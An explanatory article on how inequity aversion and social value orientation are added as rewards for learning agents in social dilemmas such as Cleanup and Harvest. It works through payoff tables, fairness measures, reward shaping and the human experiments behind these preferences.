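# Inequity aversion and social value orientation as designed rewards in multi-agent learning

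## Social dilemmas, selfish learners and added rewards

Inequity aversion, a concept from behavioural economics, is a dislike of unequal outcomes. Social value orientation, from social psychology, is the rate at which a person trades their own gain against someone else's. Since 2018 researchers have added both to the rewards of learning agents, because agents that learn only from their own rewards usually do badly in games where self-interest hurts the group. With the added term, agents often cooperate and sometimes also split the proceeds fairly evenly. It is less clear whether they learn fairness themselves or their designers build it in.

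### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

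Game theorists label the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation, here 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1), T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 5) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). The fourth condition is a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. These terms name the inequalities and don't describe a player's state of mind. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Greed alone gives the game of Chicken and fear alone gives the Stag Hunt, as Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness over Equality*.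 In a Stag Hunt, a player would cooperate if sure that the other player would too.

### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the sum of future rewards, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99 per step, the default that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and one 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much.

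The simplest way to train several agents in the same environment is to let each one learn separately. These independent learners treat one another as part of the environment and do not reason about what the others are learning, even though each agent's environment changes as the others change. A selfish learner is an independent learner trained only on its own rewards from the game.

### Dilemmas played over many steps

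Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a single choice, but fishing a lake sustainably takes many choices, none of which is cooperative or uncooperative by itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. They take a game of many steps and two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting, then play the policies against each other and enter the long-run returns in a two-by-two table like the one above. If the table meets the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

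Researchers have to choose the criterion that separates the two sets of policies. In the game Gathering, where two agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, the researchers used how often an agent fired. A policy can also belong to neither set.

A two-by-two table cannot represent a social dilemma with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) restates the definition for any number of players. Each player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than by cooperating while the others defect. Either fear (defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate) or greed (defecting earns more when many do) must also hold. The dilemma is intertemporal if the policy that earns the most over any sufficiently short stretch of play is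 a defecting one, with the harm arriving later.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows these conditions on one graph. The horizontal axis is the number of other players who cooperate. One line shows the remaining player's payoff for cooperating, and the other shows the payoff for defecting. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation line runs from 0 to 3 and the defection line from 1 to 5. The defection line is higher at both the left end (fear) and the right end (greed). But the right end of the cooperation line (3) is above the left end of the defection line (1), so everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

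Nobody can work out these lines on paper for a game with moving agents and regrowing apples, so researchers estimate them from trained agents. Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators and defectors by changing the games. In one they stopped some agents from picking apples where apples were scarce. In the other they removed some agents' ability to do the communal work and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to do it. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, used agents trained on a reward shared by the whole group as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, then averaged the results over 30 episodes. Both approaches confirm that the games are dilemmas for the policies tested, but leave open whether some other policy would escape the dilemma.

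### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the research uses two games. In both, players move around a grid, a player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. There are usually five players, and each sees only the part of the map around it, an area of 15 by 15 squares in the original versions.

Cleanup has an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Past a certain level none grow at all. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning works only at close range, which means leaving the orchard, and it earns the cleaner nothing. The apples it produces then appear on the other side of the map, within easy reach of anyone who stayed behind. (Versions differ. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) variant charges the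 cleaner 1 each time.)

In Harvest, an apple grows back only if there are uneaten apples near it, and it grows back faster when there are more of them. In the 2018 version, the chance of regrowth at each step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant called HarvestPatch, in which the apples grow in separate clumps, and they call the last apple in a clump "endangered". Leaving that apple uneaten benefits the group, but the next agent to pass can eat it.

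Players in both games also carry a beam that fines others. A hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the reward of the player who fired it. Fining therefore never directly increases a player's own reward, though the target may learn to behave differently.

### Why selfish learners fail

These agents can learn restraint when alone. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built the game from which Harvest descends. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since any apple it left was still there for it later.

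Groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were bad at collecting apples, so the supply lasted. Then they became good at it and depleted the supply. At the low point, the map was bare about 500 steps into an episode, and the agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. From around episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its starting level, because agents learned to use the beam on their rivals. In this early version, the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps, so fewer agents were collecting apples at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

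Selfish learners can sustain a commons, though imperfectly, by excluding each other, and inequality rose on maps that made exclusion easier. Agents can't exclude each other with the fining beam in the later games, because an agent that loses 50 points stays on the map and can keep eating.

The selfish learners of Hughes and colleagues failed at both later games, Cleanup and Harvest. One reason the paper gives for why cooperation is hard to find is the collective action problem, in which a single agent gains little by changing its behavior unless others change too. Guo and colleagues found that apples grow in their version of Cleanup only when at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no benefit. Once enough others are cleaning, the agent does better by staying in the orchard, so its motive to defect is greed. In their open-map Harvest, the motive is fear,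 because one defector stripping patches severely cuts everyone else's returns, and an agent that holds back only leaves more for the defector to take.

The other reason is credit assignment over time, the problem of connecting an action with consequences that arrive much later. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward immediately. The resulting smaller harvest comes hundreds of steps later, so it is heavily discounted and mixed up with the effects of what four other agents did in the meantime.

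Guo and colleagues' agents had a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest when trained on individual reward. With a common reward, where every agent receives the group's total, the same learning algorithm reached 970 and 420. The agents were therefore able to learn to cooperate, but individual reward did not lead them to do so. McKee and colleagues saw much the same in populations set to the selfish end of social value orientation. These agents learned to stop fining each other but improved little after that, averaging 587.6 in HarvestPatch and −9.9 in Cleanup. In October 2026, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose reported in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that selfish learners using PPO, a standard modern training method, still rarely clean the river.

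If every agent receives the group total as its reward, an idle agent gets as much as a busy one, and it is hard to identify which of an agent's actions helped. In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, the best return, about 1,780, came when each agent weighted another agent's reward half as much as its own.

### Measuring how a group does

A single agent's score is a poor measure of how a group performs, so Perolat and colleagues introduced several measures that later work has kept. Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards. Some papers divide it by the number of steps, and maps and group sizes vary, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A high value means that rewards were still available late in the episode.

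The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N it is

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0.2 when one agent in a group of five takes everything. It divides by the group's total earnings, so it needs careful interpretation when selfish learners do worst. A total near zero makes the score meaningless, and fines can push it above 1.

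Nash welfare combines production and balance. Mohamed and colleagues compute it for Cleanup by adding 1 to each agent's return, taking the geometric mean, and then subtracting 1. The three measures have the following values in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Collective return | Equality score | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
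| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The equality score does not distinguish shared success from shared failure, and collective return barely reflects the exploitation of a single player. For example, one group of five agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Cleanup looked highly cooperative by collective return alone, producing 1,530 apples, or about 300 per agent. Yet its Nash welfare was only 70, because the poorest agent earned nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning.

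### Given and effective payoffs

Changing what agents are rewarded for has an older counterpart in psychology, the interdependence theory that Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in full in 1978. According to the theory, people often don't act on the payoffs set by a game's rules, which it calls the "given matrix". Each player transforms these payoffs according to how much they care about the other's outcome, and acts on the resulting "effective matrix". McKee and colleagues applied this scheme to learning agents. The given payoffs are the rewards from the game. The designer adds an intrinsic reward, meaning one that does not come from the game, and the agent trains on the sum, which is its effective payoffs. Inequity aversion and social value orientation are both social preferences, meaning that the intrinsic reward depends on how other agents are doing.

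*Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* lists some simple payoff transformations. An individualistic player counts only their own payoff, an altruistic player counts only the other's, and a cooperative player adds the two together. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperative in this sense, each gets 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from defecting. Against a defector, each gets 5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Players who maximise their transformed payoffs will therefore always cooperate, because the transformation has removed the dilemma.

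Cleanup is a less clear case. A term that penalises unequal rewards doesn't tell agents to clean the river, so they still have to learn that cleaning helps and when to do it. In the inequity-averse groups that Hughes and colleagues trained, two of the five agents ended up doing most of the cleaning, an arrangement nobody had specified. They present their results as helping to explain how large-scale cooperation emerges and persists. But they built in the dislike of inequality from the start of training and chose its strength, and selfish learners in the same games did not come to cooperate. It is therefore unclear what the results show about where norms come from, since the agents became fair after a designer added a fairness term to their rewards.

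## What the two reward terms do to a game's payoffs

Inequity aversion and social value orientation are both formulas that convert a game's payoffs into effective payoffs, so their effect on a small game can be calculated directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequity aversion can make mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection stays stable too. Social value orientation has two forms. The first can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, and the second works much like inequity aversion. In longer games the same weights have far larger effects, because an agent is penalized for an unequal reward again at every step until the difference fades.

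### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the formula in 1999 as a model of human behaviour, and Hughes and colleagues adopted it for learning agents. In a game with N players, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff, and the sums run over the other players. The first sum measures how far the player is behind those who earned more, and α sets the penalty for being behind. The second measures how far the player is ahead of those who earned less, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though the evidence is mixed.

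In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player choosing the row now has these effective payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −5α |
| **Defect** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives at least as high a payoff as defecting once β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −5α, which is always less than the 1 from defecting. Mutual defection therefore remains a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone) whatever the weights. A β above 0.4 removes the greed from the game, but α adds to the fear, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

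With β at 0.6 and α at 0, cooperating is the better choice for a player who is more than 50% sure that the other will cooperate. This threshold rises to 80% if α is also 0.6, and to 96% if α is 5. Aversion to being behind therefore makes cooperation riskier in a single round.

Rearranging the inequity-aversion formula for two players shows that the same agent is mildly altruistic when ahead and competitive when behind. When it is ahead, its utility is (1 − β)rᵢ + βrⱼ, which increases with the other player's payoff. When it is behind, its utility is (1 + α)rᵢ − αrⱼ, which decreases as the other player's payoff grows. If β is above 1, an agent that is ahead would even gain by throwing away some of its own payoff.

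Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With those weights, an agent in the table above gets 4.75 for exploiting a cooperator and −25 for being exploited. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a harsher one. Their own games differ from it in two important ways, since agents can fine each other and rewards arrive over time.

Suppose a defector has just exploited a cooperator, leaving the cooperator with 0 and the defector with 5, and the cooperator can now fire the fining beam from Cleanup and Harvest. Firing subtracts 1 from the cooperator's payoff and 50 from the defector's, which leaves −1 and −45. With the weights above, the cooperator's utility is −25 if it does nothing and −1 − 0.05 × 44, or −3.2, if it fires, so firing is much better. A defector facing such a player can expect to lose by defecting. Hughes and colleagues call this the indirect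 mechanism. In the direct mechanism, a defector's own lead reduces its utility, which discourages it from defecting.

Of the moral views, inequity aversion most resembles egalitarianism, but it is self-centred, because a gap between two other players does not reduce the agent's reward. The beam example also illustrates a standard objection to egalitarianism, which philosophers call levelling down. Firing lowers both players' given payoffs and reduces their total from 5 to −46, yet the inequity-averse player counts it as an improvement.

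### Social value orientation as a weighted sum

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, note that most versions of social value orientation are linear: a weight times one's own reward plus a weight times the others'. An angle φ can set both weights:

Uᵢ = cos φ · rᵢ + sin φ · r̄

where r̄ is the average payoff of the other players. At 0 degrees only the player's own payoff counts, and at 90 degrees only the others' payoffs count. The effective payoffs are:

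| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 cos φ + 3 sin φ | 5 sin φ |
| **Defect** | 5 cos φ | cos φ + sin φ |

Cooperating is better than defecting against a cooperator when tan φ is above 2/3 (an angle of about 33.7 degrees), and against a defector when tan φ is above 1/4 (about 14.0 degrees). Above 33.7 degrees, cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Between the two angles, the game is Chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Below 14.0 degrees, it is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

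The same thresholds are simpler to write when the two weights add up to 1. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives them for any payoffs as (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S), which are 0.4 and 0.2 here. The 0.4 matches the threshold for β because a player who defects on a cooperator is ahead, and inequity aversion in a player who is ahead is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. The two preferences differ when the player is behind. At 45 degrees, being exploited has an effective payoff of 3.54, compared with 1.41 for mutual defection, because the exploiter's payoff of 5 counts as a gain. This removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, but it also makes the player easy to exploit.

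With two players, a 45-degree weighted sum is utilitarian because it ranks outcomes by their total payoff alone. This doesn't hold in larger groups, because r̄ is the average of the other players' payoffs. In a group of five, a 45-degree agent gives each of the other four a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To weight everyone equally, it would need an angle of about 76 degrees, where tan φ is 4. At 90 degrees the agent is a pure altruist and gives its own payoff no weight, which a utilitarian would consider a mistake.

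The effect of a given angle can depend on how the reward is implemented. Mohamed and colleagues add the weighted sum to the agent's own reward, after multiplying it by a strength α (not the α of inequity aversion). In a single-round game, an agent with φ at 45 degrees and a strength of 1 would then weight its own payoff at 1.71 and the other's at 0.71. This is equivalent to an angle of 22.5 degrees in the plain formula, which is too low to make cooperation dominant. For cooperation to be dominant with φ at 45 degrees, the strength would have to exceed about 2.8.

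### Social value orientation as a target angle

McKee and colleagues use the angle differently. They first compute the angle that describes how rewards have actually fallen,

θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

and then penalise the agent for its distance from a target angle θ*:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ|

The weight w sets how much each unit of distance costs. If everyone earns the same, θ is 45 degrees. It is 0 degrees for an agent that earns everything and 90 degrees for one that earns nothing while others earn something. An agent with a target of 45 degrees has these effective payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with angles in degrees:

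| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −45w |
| **Defect** | 5 − 45w | 1 |

This is the inequity aversion table with α and β both equal to 9w. Cooperating with a cooperator is a best response once w reaches about 0.044, and mutual defection is an equilibrium at every w. The outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 3) both have an angle of 45 degrees, so both satisfy the preference completely. Only the agent's own reward, the rᵢ at the front of the formula, makes (3, 3) better. A 45-degree target therefore rewards equality and not welfare, like a strict egalitarianism that ignores how much there is to share. A 45-degree weighted sum instead depends only on the total reward, however it is divided.

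At a target of 90 degrees the table becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 45w | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 − 90w | 1 − 45w |

Cooperation is dominant once w exceeds about 0.044. But an agent can meet the 90-degree target only by earning nothing while others earn something, which is closer to self-denial than to benevolence. When w is 0.2, each player gets −6 from mutual cooperation and 0 from being exploited, so each would prefer that the other take the reward. In McKee and colleagues' populations with this target, a few agents did end up with most of the reward.

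The angle depends only on the ratio between rewards, so if a designer multiplies every payoff by ten, w must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. If nobody has earned anything, as at the start of every Cleanup episode, the ratio is 0/0 and the angle is undefined, so the program needs a convention for that case. The effect of w also depends on the angle's units. McKee and colleagues set w to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. A w of 0.2 subtracts 9 from the payoff for exploiting a cooperator if the angle is in degrees, which removes the temptation to defect, but only 0.16 if it is in radians, which barely reduces it.

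Wei and colleagues combine altruism and fairness in a single formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function. For two players it is

U = (a · rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a) · rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how selfish the player is. When ρ is 1, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum of the two payoffs. As ρ falls, the smaller payoff matters more, until in the limit it is the only one that matters. This limit corresponds to the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of judging a society by its worst-off members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal weights on both players, cooperating is always the best response to a cooperator. But when ρ is below about 0.43, being exploited is worth less than mutual defection, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again. A stronger preference for fairness therefore turns a game whose only equilibrium was mutual cooperation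 back into a Stag Hunt.

### Rewards that arrive at different times

These formulas compare final payoffs, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest eat their apples at different moments. If two agents each eat one apple every ten steps, five steps apart, they earn the same. Comparing their rewards one step at a time would still put each agent an apple ahead once and an apple behind once in every ten steps, for a total penalty of α + β. If one agent never ate while the other continued, its penalty over the same ten steps would be only α, so the comparison would penalise it less for earning nothing than for earning an equal share.

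Hughes and colleagues therefore compare reward traces. Player j's trace at step t is

eⱼ(t) = d · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where the decay d is slightly below 1, so recent rewards count most and old ones gradually drop out. The agent's reward for the step becomes

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The last term has a misprinted subscript in the original paper. Agents can also observe everyone's trace, unlike selfish learners in the standard game.

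Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, set the decay to 0.975 per step, so a reward loses half its weight in about 27 steps. For the two agents who take turns eating, the gaps between their traces over ten steps add up to about 2.5 in each direction. For an agent that never eats while one rival eats every ten steps, they add up to 40. Comparing traces therefore distinguishes the two cases, which comparing rewards step by step does not.

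The decaying reward totals also make the weights much stronger than they look. The following calculation, which no paper discussed here publishes, combines the weights of Hughes and colleagues with the decay factor of Wang and colleagues, 0.975. If an agent that is ahead of all the others eats one more apple, its lead is 1 larger than it would otherwise have been at that step, 0.975 larger at the next, about 0.95 larger at the one after, and so on. These increases sum to 1/(1 − 0.975), or 40. With β at 0.05, the total penalty is 40 × 0.05 = 2, twice the reward for eating the apple.

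The charge is at most two apples. It is smaller if the others catch up in the meantime or the episode ends. Discounting also reduces it, because later charges count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the charge comes to about 1.4 apples. Even so, an agent that is well ahead is better off leaving the apple.

An apple reduces the penalty for being behind if an agent is behind all the others, and increases the penalty for being ahead if it is ahead of them. The weight on being behind, α, is a hundred times the weight on being ahead, β. Before discounting, an apple is worth 1 + 40 × 5 = 201 to an agent that stays behind and −1 to an agent that stays ahead. In the game's original payoffs, it is worth 1 to both.

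This helps explain how a β of 0.05 could matter when the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to require 0.4. Ignoring discounting, if two agents play one round and then wait for the traces to fade, a β of 0.01 is enough to make cooperating with a cooperator more rewarding than defecting. But fear grows by the same factor, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The total penalty depends as much on the decay as on β. At a decay of 0.95, the series adds up to 20, and the same β takes away one apple's worth of reward instead of two. Agents in two studies that report the same β may therefore have quite different preferences. A large β can also make agents stop eating, as happened when Mohamed and colleagues gave agents access to one another's true rewards and strongly penalized being ahead.

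Traces affect the two forms of social value orientation differently. In Mohamed and colleagues' weighted sum, the agent's own reward counts once outside the trace and many times inside it, so the term outside has little effect. With the decay at 0.975 and the strength at 1, a nominal angle of 45 degrees gives an effective angle of about 44 degrees, compared with 22.5 degrees in the single-round game.

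McKee and colleagues also smooth rewards over time before computing the angle. But when nobody is eating, all the traces shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. If one agent eats an early apple and nobody else eats, its angle remains at 0 degrees indefinitely. Unlike the penalty for unequal traces, the penalty for an unequal angle therefore doesn't fade with time.

A trace records only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off even if apples are about to grow for it. Wang and colleagues also tried comparing the rewards agents expected, and Wei and colleagues apply their formula to future returns. Other variants normalise rewards before comparing them.

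### Rewards that speed up learning without changing the game

Designers often add rewards only to help an agent learn, which is called reward shaping. But if an agent gets a bonus for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, it may go round in circles to keep collecting the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state of the game a number, for example a higher number for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

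F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Any gain from moving to a better state is cancelled by an equal loss on moving back. Over a whole episode the potentials of all the states in between cancel out too, leaving only −Φ of the starting state (provided that the potential is zero at the end). The agent can't influence where it starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. (Rescaling all the rewards by a positive factor is harmless as well.)

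In 2011, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents, showing that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, they later extended it to potentials that change over time.

Unlike potential-based rewards, inequity aversion and social value orientation can change a game's equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a potential-based reward would add the same number to all four cells of a player's payoff table, because every outcome has the same starting state, so defection would still be dominant. Inequity aversion changes only the two cells where the players' payoffs differ, so it can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The weighted sum used in social value orientation can also remove mutual defection as an equilibrium.

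An inequity term has the guarantee if its potential is −β times the agent's current lead in the traces. The agent would then be penalized when a gap opened and rewarded as it closed, and the discounted penalties and rewards would cancel exactly over the episode. The agent would still get an immediate signal when it pulled ahead, but any policy that was best for a selfish agent would also be best for this one.

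Hughes and colleagues say that their inequity-aversion term changes the "effective payoff structure" and also works as an "early warning system", giving agents feedback at the moment of overconsumption. The distinction matters for explaining where fairness comes from. If the term only gave early warning, cooperative policies would already have been worthwhile under the given payoffs, and the term would have helped agents find them. If the term changes which policies are worthwhile, the designer has supplied part of the reason to cooperate. Agents could cooperate during training in either case, so their cooperation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

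Agents sometimes fail to cooperate because they haven't learned that cooperating is in their own interest. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents choose between red mushrooms, worth 1 to whoever eats them, and green ones, worth 2 split among everyone. A selfish agent is better off eating green, even though the game looks like a social dilemma, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow and the agent benefits when the others eat green later. Selfish learners ate almost only red, but they discovered the advantage of green when the researchers started with one player and added the rest gradually, without changing the payoffs.

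Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve a game's set of equilibria, but a long game can have many, and shaping can still influence which one a group of learners reaches. A group could therefore start cooperating after a designer adds a potential-based reward, even though the game's equilibria are the same as before.

### How much altruism a game needs

Game theorists have turned the thresholds above into general measures of how hard it is to cooperate in a game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium.

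The selfishness level is what a player would gain by defecting from the group's best outcome, divided by what the group would lose. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 2 (from 3 to 5) and the group loses 1 (from 6 to 5), so the level is 2.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask instead how much of their own reward players can keep. Each player keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others:

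rᵢ′ = s · rᵢ + ((1 − s) / (N − 1)) Σⱼ rⱼ

The self-interest level is the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep while cooperation is still dominant. Here, if players keep a share s, cooperating with a cooperator brings 3 and defecting against one brings 5s, so players can keep up to 60%.

| Measure | Value in this Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Weighted-sum angle | 33.7 degrees |
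| Weight on the other's payoff, if the weights add up to 1 | 0.4 |
| Selfishness level | 2 |
| Self-interest level | 0.6 |

All four values describe the same point, where the other player's payoff counts two-thirds as much as one's own. The measures can disagree about other games because Apt and Schäfer require only that some equilibrium be optimal, while Willis and colleagues require cooperating to be at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. A Stag Hunt already has an optimal equilibrium, so its selfishness level is 0. The Stag Hunt in Willis and colleagues' paper has a self-interest level of 2/3, because its players would have to share a third of their rewards to meet the stricter requirement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion with β at 0.4 meets Apt and Schäfer's requirement, but no amount of it meets the stricter one.

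This kind of altruism does not work in some games. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level is infinite in a tragedy of the commons, where players choose how much of a shared resource to use. Near the best total level of use, taking slightly more gives a player a definite gain but barely reduces the group's total. The ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss has no upper limit, so no finite concern for the group's total would stop the player from taking a little more.

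The share of rewards that players can keep also depends on who benefits from cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, a cooperator splits its help between the other two, and players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. In the other, the players form a circle and each helps only the next. If they share equally with everyone, the limit is again 3/5, but if each shares only with the player who helps it, they can keep up to 3/4. The usual forms of inequity aversion and social value orientation spread an agent's concern evenly over the group, so they can't take advantage of this structure.

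Reward transfer can produce the same effective payoffs as a weighted sum, up to a constant factor, but it does so by redistributing the rewards agents get from the game. Selfish agents could agree to exchange shares of their rewards because they all end up better off. Willis and colleagues point out that work on intrinsic rewards often doesn't explain where the extra reward comes from and relies on the agents' innate disposition.

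No formula gives the self-interest level of Cleanup or Harvest, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents. They trained groups of seven selfish agents, then had them share more and more of their rewards until the group's performance was close to its best. This was a demanding test because the agents had to unlearn their selfish policies.

In Harvest, the reward the group collected rose abruptly, from an average of 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup it rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 33% to 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%. The estimated self-interest level is between 29% and 33% for Harvest and between 25% and 29% for Cleanup.

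These estimates come from five training runs per game, and the boundary in Cleanup is statistically borderline. The level also depends on the agents' starting behavior. Agents that had first learned the game alone, and so had not learned to compete, came to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the estimated level, but they took longer.

If each agent in a group of seven keeps 25% of its reward and splits the rest equally, each of the other six receives 12.5%. An agent then values another's apple half as much as its own, as in Guo and colleagues' best Cleanup groups. In a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and the others' average reward, these weights give an angle of about 72 degrees, more than twice the angle that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires.

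## What human experiments show about fairness preferences

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both began as descriptions of people, so researchers can check how many people have these preferences. Experiments find them in some people but not in many others, and the estimates vary with the game, the country and the method. Economists still disagree about whether a dislike of inequality correctly describes what people care about.

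### The experiments behind inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) set out to explain why people look fair in some experiments and selfish in others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. Of the 875 offers Fehr and Schmidt collected from earlier studies, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and under 4% gave less than 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. Most offers were still between 40% and 50% in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months of the participants' income.

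Competition makes this generosity disappear. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or refuse the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting all the money.

Public goods games show a similar contrast. Each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a shared pot. In a typical version with four players, each player receives 50 cents for every dollar in the pot, so contributing a dollar leaves the group a dollar better off but the contributor 50 cents worse off. In the final round of 12 public goods experiments, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. But when Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let participants pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions, about 80% contributed everything in the final round.

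Fehr and Schmidt proposed that a mix of selfish and inequity-averse people could produce all these results. Under their formula, a responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s − α(1 − 2s), and one who rejects gets 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt worked back from typical rejections to values of α, and from typical offers to values of β:

| Share of people | α | Smallest acceptable share | β |
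|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Any | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 |

A person with an α of 1 would give up one dollar to make a richer opponent lose two. A proposer with a β above 0.5 would rather split the money equally than keep more than half.

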